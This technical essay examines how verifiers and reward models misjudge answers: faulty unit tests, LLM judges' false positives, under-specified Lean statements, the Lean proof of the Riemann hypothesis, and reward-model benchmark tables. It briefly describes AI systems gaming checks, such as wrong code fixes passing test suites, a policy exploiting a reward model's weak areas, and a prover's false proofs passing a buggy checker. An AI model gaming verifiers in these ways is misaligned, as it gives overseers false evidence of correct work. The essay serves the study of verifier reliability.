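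A single bad test can make a verifier reject correct code and accept wrong code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of code-writing models, gives an example from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The function should check whether every item in a list is empty, but in one test the expected answer is "True" for a list whose first item contains the numbers 1 and 2. A correct function fails this test, and the report shows an incorrect function that passes the whole suite.

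More tests don't settle every case, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task, with the roughly 105 per task that EvalPlus generated. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in which a small model in training was rewarded for a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong code, and for two other models the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%. The remaining failures included cases where the extended tests were at fault. A developer who used the extended tests as the gold label for the first model would count about twice as many false positives as the audit confirmed.

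Running the tests again doesn't help, because a wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time. Zhang contrasts these consistent errors with the random ones that many studies of noisy verifiers assume, which tend to average out over repeated attempts.

The tests for larger pieces of software have gaps too. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check models' fixes for real bugs in open-source projects. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated search found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and did so at the first attempt for 18.4%. Because the search was looking for such fixes, these figures show how many tasks have a gap, not how often an honest attempt produces a wrong fix that passes. Test suites usually err by accepting too much, but when a language model wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the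 known correct fix.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for it, but this flexibility often comes with more false positives. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based matcher had a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 10.4%. A language model did worse on both, with rates of 33.6% and 16.2%. Some model-based verifiers also accept empty or formulaic answers. Huang and colleagues found this weakness mainly in verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

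Judges are much more accurate when they have a reference answer. On the main set of VerifyBench, Llama 4 Scout judged 90% of responses correctly with the reference and 74% without it. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 95.8% with the reference.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest on this set, at 72.6%, but human annotators had found 709 of the responses wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute the surplus of wrong responses to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers. The set doesn't show how common such disputed cases are, and today's stronger models would probably score higher on it.

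Error rates also depend on the questions and on the model that wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which verifiers without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifiers caught fell from 68% to 17%. A verifier's false positive rate on a weak model's answers is therefore a poor guide to its rate on a strong model's. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In another study, nine leading judges tended to make the same mistakes, so their votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

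Not all verifiers lean towards accepting answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, which may have made the errors easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

One way to limit false positives is to run a matcher first and give the language model only the answers the matcher rejects. Huang and colleagues tried this with Math-Verify and a small model trained for verification. On the mathematics dataset where Math-Verify had the lowest recall, the combination raised recall from 0.877 to 0.976 and lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.980. The gain in recall is worth the small loss of precision on a fixed set of answers, but the result doesn't show how accurate the combination would be on answers from a policy trained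 on its verdicts.

### Proof checkers

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that, in practice, a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This check removes nearly all doubt about the steps, so most of the remaining risk lies in the formal statement.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed.

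If a formal statement is accidentally false, people tend to notice because every attempt to prove it fails. A statement that is accidentally too weak is harder to catch, because it can have a valid proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example involving Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open questions. Nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the one Erdős intended until an AI system, Aristotle, found a trivial proof of it.

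Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these concern the same problem in different versions, and some are harmless. But 398 come with a certificate that a computer can check, showing for example that a statement is false or that its assumptions can never all hold. Many warnings come from Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 equals 0. A mathematician who skims the formal version of a problem can easily miss their effect.

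The faults lower some benchmark scores and raise others. Two AI provers had solved none of 20 problems with certified faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a different collection, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

A valid proof may also prove something other than the advertised result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post, which adds that OpenAI never said it did. *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean proofs, describes an AI agent that contributed 21 supporting theorems to a shared project. Lean's kernel accepted them all, but none was a step towards the project's target, which remained unproved.

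### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

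The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four findings:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, which two independent programs confirmed.
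- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

People often mean only the last of these when they say that a computer has checked a proof. Even that takes more than one program, because a checker can have bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that a bug in older versions of Lean had let through at least three supposed proofs by an AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models helped people find a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules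 out the simple cheat of adding the desired result as an axiom and then citing it.

Only people could establish the first finding. In *Palomar*, which announces a registry for Lean proofs, Tao (2026) includes this match between formal and informal statements among the things that someone has to check. The check was unusually easy here. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. The statement is also short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain everything the release sets out to prove, while the other 175,185 supply the proof.

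The release also proves a generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no statement of this generalization, so the release supplies its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause explainer of the statements, points out that two of them depend on a strict inequality. Replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would include actual zeros and make the statements false. Anyone checking such a statement has to read it at that level of detail.

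Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against an error that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against one that would make it too easy to prove.

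### Is a verifier only another proxy?

Because verifiers can go wrong in so many ways, one could argue that they differ from preference models only in degree. Both stand in for what the developer wants, and people choose a verifier's reference answers, tests and formal statements, just as they choose between answers for a preference model. Gupta and Joshi lend this argument some support. They distinguish the reward that a designer intends from the one that a verifier gives, and they criticize developers for treating the verifier's reward as exact.

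Human judgment enters at every stage. Xin had to decide which kinds of rewriting each matcher should handle, and published the choices so that others could contest them. Zhang needed people to write and apply rules for separating wrong programs from faulty tests. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on experts who had read the statement.

The objection is right about accuracy. Calling a scorer a verifier is no reason to trust it more. A verifier that accepts a third of the wrong answers it checks may be worse evidence than the preference of a careful rater with an answer key.

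But the two kinds of scorer still differ in what counts as an error. A verifier's mistake can be demonstrated regardless of how many people approve of the answer. Anyone can show with arithmetic that a matcher is wrong to accept 10,001 in place of 10,000, even if the developer, the raters and every user are happy with the result. One input can expose a wrong program that passed its tests, and setting all three variables to zero refutes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

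A preference model is trained to predict raters' choices, so its errors can only be measured against those choices. On the hard problem from earlier, a model that gives the polished wrong answer a 55% chance of winning has predicted correctly. Showing that it favors a wrong answer requires an answer key, which its training did not use. Improving a preference model brings it closer to its raters, including their mistakes, while improving a verifier brings it closer to the standard it checks against.

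Even a perfect matcher will favor a false answer if the answer key is wrong, as a preference model can. But if the key gives 146 for the kennel problem, anyone who works out the sum can show that the label is false and correct it. A preference label records only that a rater preferred answer A. That remains true after someone has refuted answer A, so the label contains no error to correct.

This distinction holds only where evidence can overturn a label. VerifyBench's annotators judged responses to questions with reference answers, so a later reader can show that a label is wrong. Raters who mark answers "correct" on a quick impression produce labels that look the same, but a model trained on them may learn little more than what seems right to hurried raters. The distinction largely disappears for qualities such as whether a story is moving, because the only standard is how people respond.

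## Reading reward-model benchmarks for evidence about correctness

Most people who need a scorer choose one that somebody else has trained, and they compare the candidates in a table of benchmark results. These tables often put agreement with people next to agreement with an answer key, both as percentages, and then average them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, published a typical one. These are five of its rows, with the score of random guessing added at the bottom:

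| Scorer | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 84.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
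| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the PPE Preference column measures agreement with people's votes. The labels for PPE Correctness and JudgeBench come from answer keys, unit tests and similar checks, so these columns are direct evidence about correctness. The two RewardBench columns mix several kinds of label. The bottom row matters when comparing scores across columns. The five-point gap between GPT-4o's 64.9% on RewardBench 2 and its 59.8% on JudgeBench greatly understates how much better the first result is, because the scorer chooses among four answers on RewardBench 2 and between two on JudgeBench, so a guess is less likely to be right on RewardBench 2.

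Even the two correctness benchmarks rank scorers differently. GPT-4o leads INF-ORM, a large reward model, by 2.7 points on PPE Correctness but trails it by 10.4 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks use different questions and answers, and a scorer can be good at one set and mediocre at the other.

### PPE: votes and checked answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests scorers against both votes and checked answers. The 16,038 votes come from Chatbot Arena. Each compares two answers from a pool of 20 leading models of the time, and the requests are in more than 121 languages. A scorer gets a vote right if it ranks the two answers as the voter did, and ties don't count.

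To test correctness, the researchers took questions from five benchmarks that come with their own checkers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Each question has 32 answers, all from the same language model, which the checker labelled as correct or wrong. The researchers dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, to avoid lucky guesses and questions that were too easy. That left 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers. The main test pairs a correct answer with a wrong one to the same question and counts how often the scorer prefers the correct one.

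The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last row is a baseline that favors the longer answer.

| Scorer | Human votes | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Code | IFEval | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67 | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 67 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
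| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62 | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Length baseline | 60 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

Athene-RM-70B had the highest mean for correctness, but it gave the wrong answer the higher score in 31% of pairs. On code, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron gave the higher score to the wrong program more often than to the right one. These results are from 2024, and much stronger scorers exist now, but the pattern across the columns is still useful.

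The length baseline matched people's votes slightly more often than OffsetBias did, but OffsetBias was 18 points better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Anyone who chose between them by the first column alone would have picked the baseline, which uses only the length of each answer.

A scorer can also do well on a correctness column for reasons that have little to do with correctness. The baseline, which always prefers the longer answer, scored 31% on code, so always preferring the shorter answer would have scored about 69%, better than every scorer in the study except OffsetBias. A good score on code may therefore reflect a mild preference for shorter answers rather than an ability to find bugs. Tests that hold style constant can separate the two.

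Errors in the checkers also cause errors in the labels. MBPP-Plus uses the kind of extended test suite that Zhang audited, in which faulty tests caused some of the failures. Such errors would keep even a perfect scorer from reaching 100%, but they are unlikely to explain scores below 50%.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 more votes

Frick and colleagues also tested which benchmark scores predict the results of training with a reward model. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The small model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena users. For each reward model, the team took the highest-scored answer to each prompt as the chosen answer and drew a rejected answer at random by rank. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers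 more likely and rejected ones less likely without running a reward model during training. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine resulting models with one another and with three unmodified models.

Five of the nine models finished with a higher Arena score than the model they started from. The other four finished slightly lower, within the margin of error. Accuracy on human votes predicted these results better than any other measure the researchers tried, including all the correctness measures. They explained that "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align".

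Calculated from the published scores, the correlation with the final Arena scores is about 0.71 for accuracy on human votes and 0.60 for accuracy on correct-versus-wrong pairs. Without Athene-RM-70B, the most successful reward model, the correlations fall to about 0.55 and 0.33. With only eight or nine models, chance could easily explain why accuracy on human votes has the higher correlation.

The larger issue is that the experiment measured success by Arena votes. It therefore shows which scores predict later votes, and unsurprisingly, earlier votes predicted them well. The researchers did not check whether the nine models had become more accurate. When they adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the human-vote measures predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before. Some of the advantage of the human-vote measures therefore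 came from voters' preferences about style.

A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the Arena results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The lowest domain score in a benchmark table is therefore worth checking as well as the mean, whichever outcome a developer cares about.

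### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench*, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. In many pairs, the worse answer has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a bug or a false statement, which makes the benchmark closer to a correctness test than PPE's votes are. However, it is now much less useful for comparing good scorers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as "close to saturation".

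High RewardBench scores are also poor predictors of results on other tests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. For example, INF-ORM leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 points on RewardBench but trails it by 5 on PPE Correctness (see the table at the start of this section). Among the top models that Frick and colleagues used for training, higher RewardBench scores went with worse Arena results.

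RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues first released it in 2025 and published it in revised form at the ICLR conference in 2026. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the scorer has to rank the right one first. A scorer that ranks a right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

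About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so a scorer is less likely to have seen them in training. The labels come from a different process in each domain. The last column gives the best score in the paper's list of leading scorers.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the answers got their labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no false statements | Two language models had to agree | 87.2% |
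| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program checked the constraint, and people checked the result | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right result | Language models voted on the result, and people checked every item | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as it should | GPT-4o applied written criteria, and people checked every item | 96.9% |
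| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong answers responded to an altered question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | People wrote and checked the items with AI help | 90.6% |

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer has to rank every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones, so a strong preference for "red" over "green" can lower its score.

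Factuality matters most to many users, and its labels need the most care. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. If both models accepted the same false claim, the label is probably wrong, and a scorer that makes the same error gets credit for it. The filter also removed disputed cases, which are often the ones where a user most needs help.

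In more than half of the factuality items, the wrong answers come from a language model that was told to include subtle errors. Reward models caught these planted errors more easily than errors that language models made on their own. The factuality score therefore probably overstates how well a scorer would catch unplanted errors.

The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so Ties counts as much as Focus, which has almost five times as many prompts. In the paper's list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with 84.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was fifth with 79.5%. Someone interested only in correctness might instead average factuality, precise instruction following and math. On that measure, Skywork scores 76.2% and Gemini moves up to second with 75.7%. Most of the gap between their overall scores came from Focus, where Skywork scored 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%.

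LLM judges in the list also had a small advantage, because Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways and reported the higher of its two scores. One prompt asked the judge to pick the best of four answers, and the other asked it to rate each answer.

### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had a small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and had 113 reward models each pick one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. Six of the seven tests have checkable answers, so this is evidence about correctness as well as general quality. The factuality domain predicted these results best, and the math domain was especially informative about results in mathematics and coding.

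The effect is smaller than the correlation suggests. Among the reward models with detailed results, one that scored 49.8% on RewardBench 2 reached an average of 48.0 when it picked the answers, and one that scored 72.9% reached 56.4. A 23-point difference on the benchmark therefore corresponded to a difference of about 8 points in the average score of the chosen answers.

The researchers also chose a weak model to write the answers because, when they tried stronger ones, most of the 16 answers were already correct and the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer with a strong policy therefore can't assume that the 0.87 still holds.

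The link to RLHF was much weaker. Using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the team trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tests of ability. The model averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 scores | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, with matching training prompts | 50% to 69% | 59.5 to 60.7 |
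| Five from another family, or with other training prompts | 66% to 73% | 54.5 to 58.5 |
| Three deliberately weak ones | 6% to 42% | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Very low benchmark scores predicted poor training results. Above about 50%, higher scores brought no further gain, and the reward models with the highest scores gave some of the worst results because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. Without the three lowest-scoring reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.72. This mostly reflects the difference between the two larger groups, so it doesn't show that a better score does harm. Still, picking the top scorer from the leaderboard would have been a mistake in this experiment. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model family.

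### A correlation of 0.93

These experiments also produced the best evidence against treating preference and correctness as separate measurements. Across the 17 reward models, PPE's human-preference and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.93. If that held generally, someone choosing a reward model could use either score and make the same choice.

The 0.93 correlation is largely due to the three deliberately weak models, and it falls to about 0.63 without them. Malik and colleagues trained these three on flipped preference labels, which marked the worse answer as the better one. The weakest agreed with 36.2% of human votes and preferred the correct answer 40.0% of the time. The 14 other reward models all scored between 59% and 64% on votes and between 57% and 65% on correctness.

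*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results for another 12 scorers, all conventional reward models that output a single score. Across the 11 older ones, the two PPE columns have a correlation of about −0.1. Adding the twelfth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is far ahead of the rest in both columns, raises it to about 0.76. A correlation across scorers thus depends heavily on how different the scorers are. It is high when the list includes very good or very bad ones, and is little help in choosing between close competitors.

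Scores on the two tests are still related. A scorer that has learned to favor bad answers will do badly on both, and one built on a more capable language model will tend to do better on both. Careful labelling can also improve both scores. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Liu and colleagues required human raters to use a search engine when checking facts and to have a language model run any code they were judging. The raters' choices then guided the language models that labelled much more data. Such labels record preferences, but they also contain a good deal of information about correctness.

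Even a perfect correlation would not make these scorers good verifiers, because it shows only that they come in the same order. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. People prefer the correct answer on 80 of them and the wrong answer on the other 20, as they did on the 55% problem from earlier. Four invented scorers get these results:

| Scorer | Agrees with people (of 100) | Picks the correct answer (of 100) | Correct where people are right (of 80) | Correct where people are wrong (of 20) |
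|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 57 | 48 | 9 |
| B | 69 | 63 | 56 | 7 |
| C | 79 | 69 | 64 | 5 |
| D | 89 | 75 | 72 | 3 |

The correlation between the first two columns of numbers is exactly 1. D scores best on both measures, but it picks the wrong answer to a quarter of the questions, and it is the worst of the four on the 20 questions that people get wrong. As a scorer gets better at predicting people's choices, it picks more correct answers overall because people get most of the questions right. A scorer that always agreed with people would get 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong.

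PPE can't show whether real scorers behave like this, because its votes and its checked answers come from different prompts. Finding out would require both human votes and correctness labels on the same pairs of answers.

### JudgeBench, RewardMATH and recent scores

JudgeBench (Tan et al., 2024) tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Its method can turn any dataset with known answers and a way of checking them into a test for judges (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). The published set has 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair (*FastGuide*, 2026), so a judge gains nothing from recognizing a better model's style.

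With 350 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so small gaps between judges mean little. Scores also depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 59.7% for the reward model ArmoRM, while Wang and colleagues report 53.2%. Comparing scorers within one study is safer than comparing them across two.

RewardMATH, also from 2024, covers only mathematics. Malik and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that measure accuracy with more than two answers per problem, though it reuses problems from existing tests. A narrow benchmark like this can be more informative than a broad average for someone who needs a scorer for mathematics, provided its problems are as hard as the ones the scorer will grade.

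A scorer can look much more reliable on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested leading scorers from RewardBench on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems from the kennel example. The best scorer, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, rated a language model's wrong answer above the known solution in only 3.11% of cases. On the harder questions in PPE Correctness, Liu and colleagues found that a closely related Nemotron model preferred the wrong answer in 36.8% of pairs.

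The denominator of the 3.11% also seems to include problems that the language model had solved, where this error was impossible. If the answers came from the study's main model, which solves about 76% of GSM8K, then roughly 13% of its wrong answers beat the known solution. A low error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

The best scores are now far higher than in 2024, when GPT-4o performed close to chance on JudgeBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) compared four general LLM judges with 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing out reasoning. The table shows a few of them. The MT-Bench column measures agreement with human judgments, and the last column shows how often the top-ranked of 16 answers was correct.

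| Judge | MT-Bench (human judgments) | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | not tested | 94.7% | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | not tested | 93.1% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.4% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | 70.1% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| d1, a decision model | 85.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 91.7% (with a reference answer) |

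GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Haiku agree with human judgments at nearly the same rate, but their JudgeBench scores are 14 points apart. The decision model d1 agrees with people more often than GPT-5.6 without reasoning does, but scores seven points lower on JudgeBench. Letting GPT-5.6 reason before its verdict raises its JudgeBench score by nearly nine points, presumably because it can work out the answer first.

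*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a simpler judge that compares numerical representations of the texts. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, no better than chance.

The RewardBench 2 figures in Subramanian's study come from a sample of 300 prompts. The full set it used for checking has 1,763 prompts, the benchmark's total without Ties. The 88.5% for Opus therefore isn't comparable with Skywork's 84.1%, which is an average over all six domains, including Ties. The PPE column isn't comparable with Athene's 69% either, because picking one answer from 16 is a different test from choosing between two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database page with results for 188 scorers, still lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

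Subramanian also gave the decision models a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 and asked whether each response agreed with it. On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about level with the reasoning judges. On RewardBench 2, the reference answer lowered the scores of the four best decision models by 1 to 8 points, probably because many of the prompts test refusals or staying on topic, where there is no final answer to match. Of the two benchmarks, only JudgeBench consists entirely of questions where checking the answer is the whole task.

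High scores on public correctness tests may also partly reflect memorization. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench draw on published datasets, so a language model may have seen their questions and answers in training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk for PPE, and it is one reason Malik and colleagues collected unpublished prompts. A judge that has memorized benchmark answers may do much worse on unpublished questions.

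## Testing a scorer on answers of known correctness

A public benchmark tests a scorer on other people's questions, usually with answers from other people's models. Before using a scorer as a verifier, a developer needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers that their own policy gives to their own questions. Finding out takes a set of answers with gold labels, a few measurements and some deliberate attempts to mislead the scorer.

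### Collecting the answers

The test answers should come from the policy that the scorer will grade, because errors made by another model or planted by someone may be easier to catch. The developer draws many answers to each question, perhaps 16 or 32, and labels each one with the best check available. If a program supplies the labels, a person should review a sample, especially where the scorer and the label disagree, since faulty tests and answer keys are common.

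On some questions, the answers will be all right or all wrong. These questions can't show whether the scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones, so ranking benchmarks tend to drop them. They should stay in this test because they will also come up when the scorer is used. If the policy always gets a question wrong, a good verifier has to reject every answer to it.

The test answers should also be in the format that the scorer will receive in use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a test of moral judgment on which five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 when each item appeared as the reply to a fixed yes/no question. With an instruction that matched the task, the same models scored between 0.693 and 0.787.

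### From a ranking to a pass mark

The simplest measurement is pairwise accuracy, which is how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. But a verifier has to accept or reject one answer at a time, so a scorer used as a verifier also needs a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted (the false positive rate). The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, and the developer picks a point on it.

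Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and that at the chosen threshold the scorer accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Rejected | 40 | 560 | 600 |

Only 160 of the 400 accepted answers are correct, or 40%. That is twice the share among all the answers, so the scorer is useful as a filter, but nobody should treat its approval as evidence that an answer is right. In general, if a share b of the answers is correct and the scorer accepts a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

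share of accepted answers that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

With the same t and f, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 73% for a policy that gets half its answers right and 12% for one that gets 5% right. A developer can also use the formula to set a requirement before the test begins. If 20% of answers are correct and the developer wants 90% of accepted answers to be correct, a scorer that accepts 80% of the correct answers can have a false positive rate of at most 2.2%.

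A scorer can rank answers perfectly within each question and still have no usable threshold. Suppose it gives 5 to the correct answer and 4 to the wrong answer on one question, and 1 and 0 on another. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but no single threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 3, for example, accepts both answers to the first question and rejects both answers to the second.

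Training on preferences does not prevent this, because the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same when all the scores on a question shift up or down together. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well a threshold carries over to new questions. For each of six reward models, they set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for helpfulness. The same thresholds kept between 26% and 35% of the other half, but five of the six kept between 46% and 60% of a second collection, HelpSteer2.

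Subtracting each question's average score to correct for differences between questions made selection worse on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of all answers. When they first subtracted the average score of other answers to the same question, the share of kept answers that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. A question's average score evidently carries some information about how well the policy did on it, and the subtraction removes that too.

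A better approach is to use the gold labels to convert scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, recommends adding such a calibration layer before using a Bradley–Terry score as a safety gate. The developer can fit P(correct) = σ(u + v × score) on half of the questions and check the result on the other half. All the answers to one question must stay in the same half. The fitted curve is an average over questions like those in the test, so it can't correct a scorer whose scale shifts from one question to the next, and a new kind of question needs a new fit.

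Agreement between scores and labels across the whole set can overstate how well a scorer chooses among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and 67% of its pairwise comparisons were ties. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing among answers to one prompt. A test report should therefore give the tie rate, as well as accuracy across the whole set and within prompts.

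### How many questions the test needs

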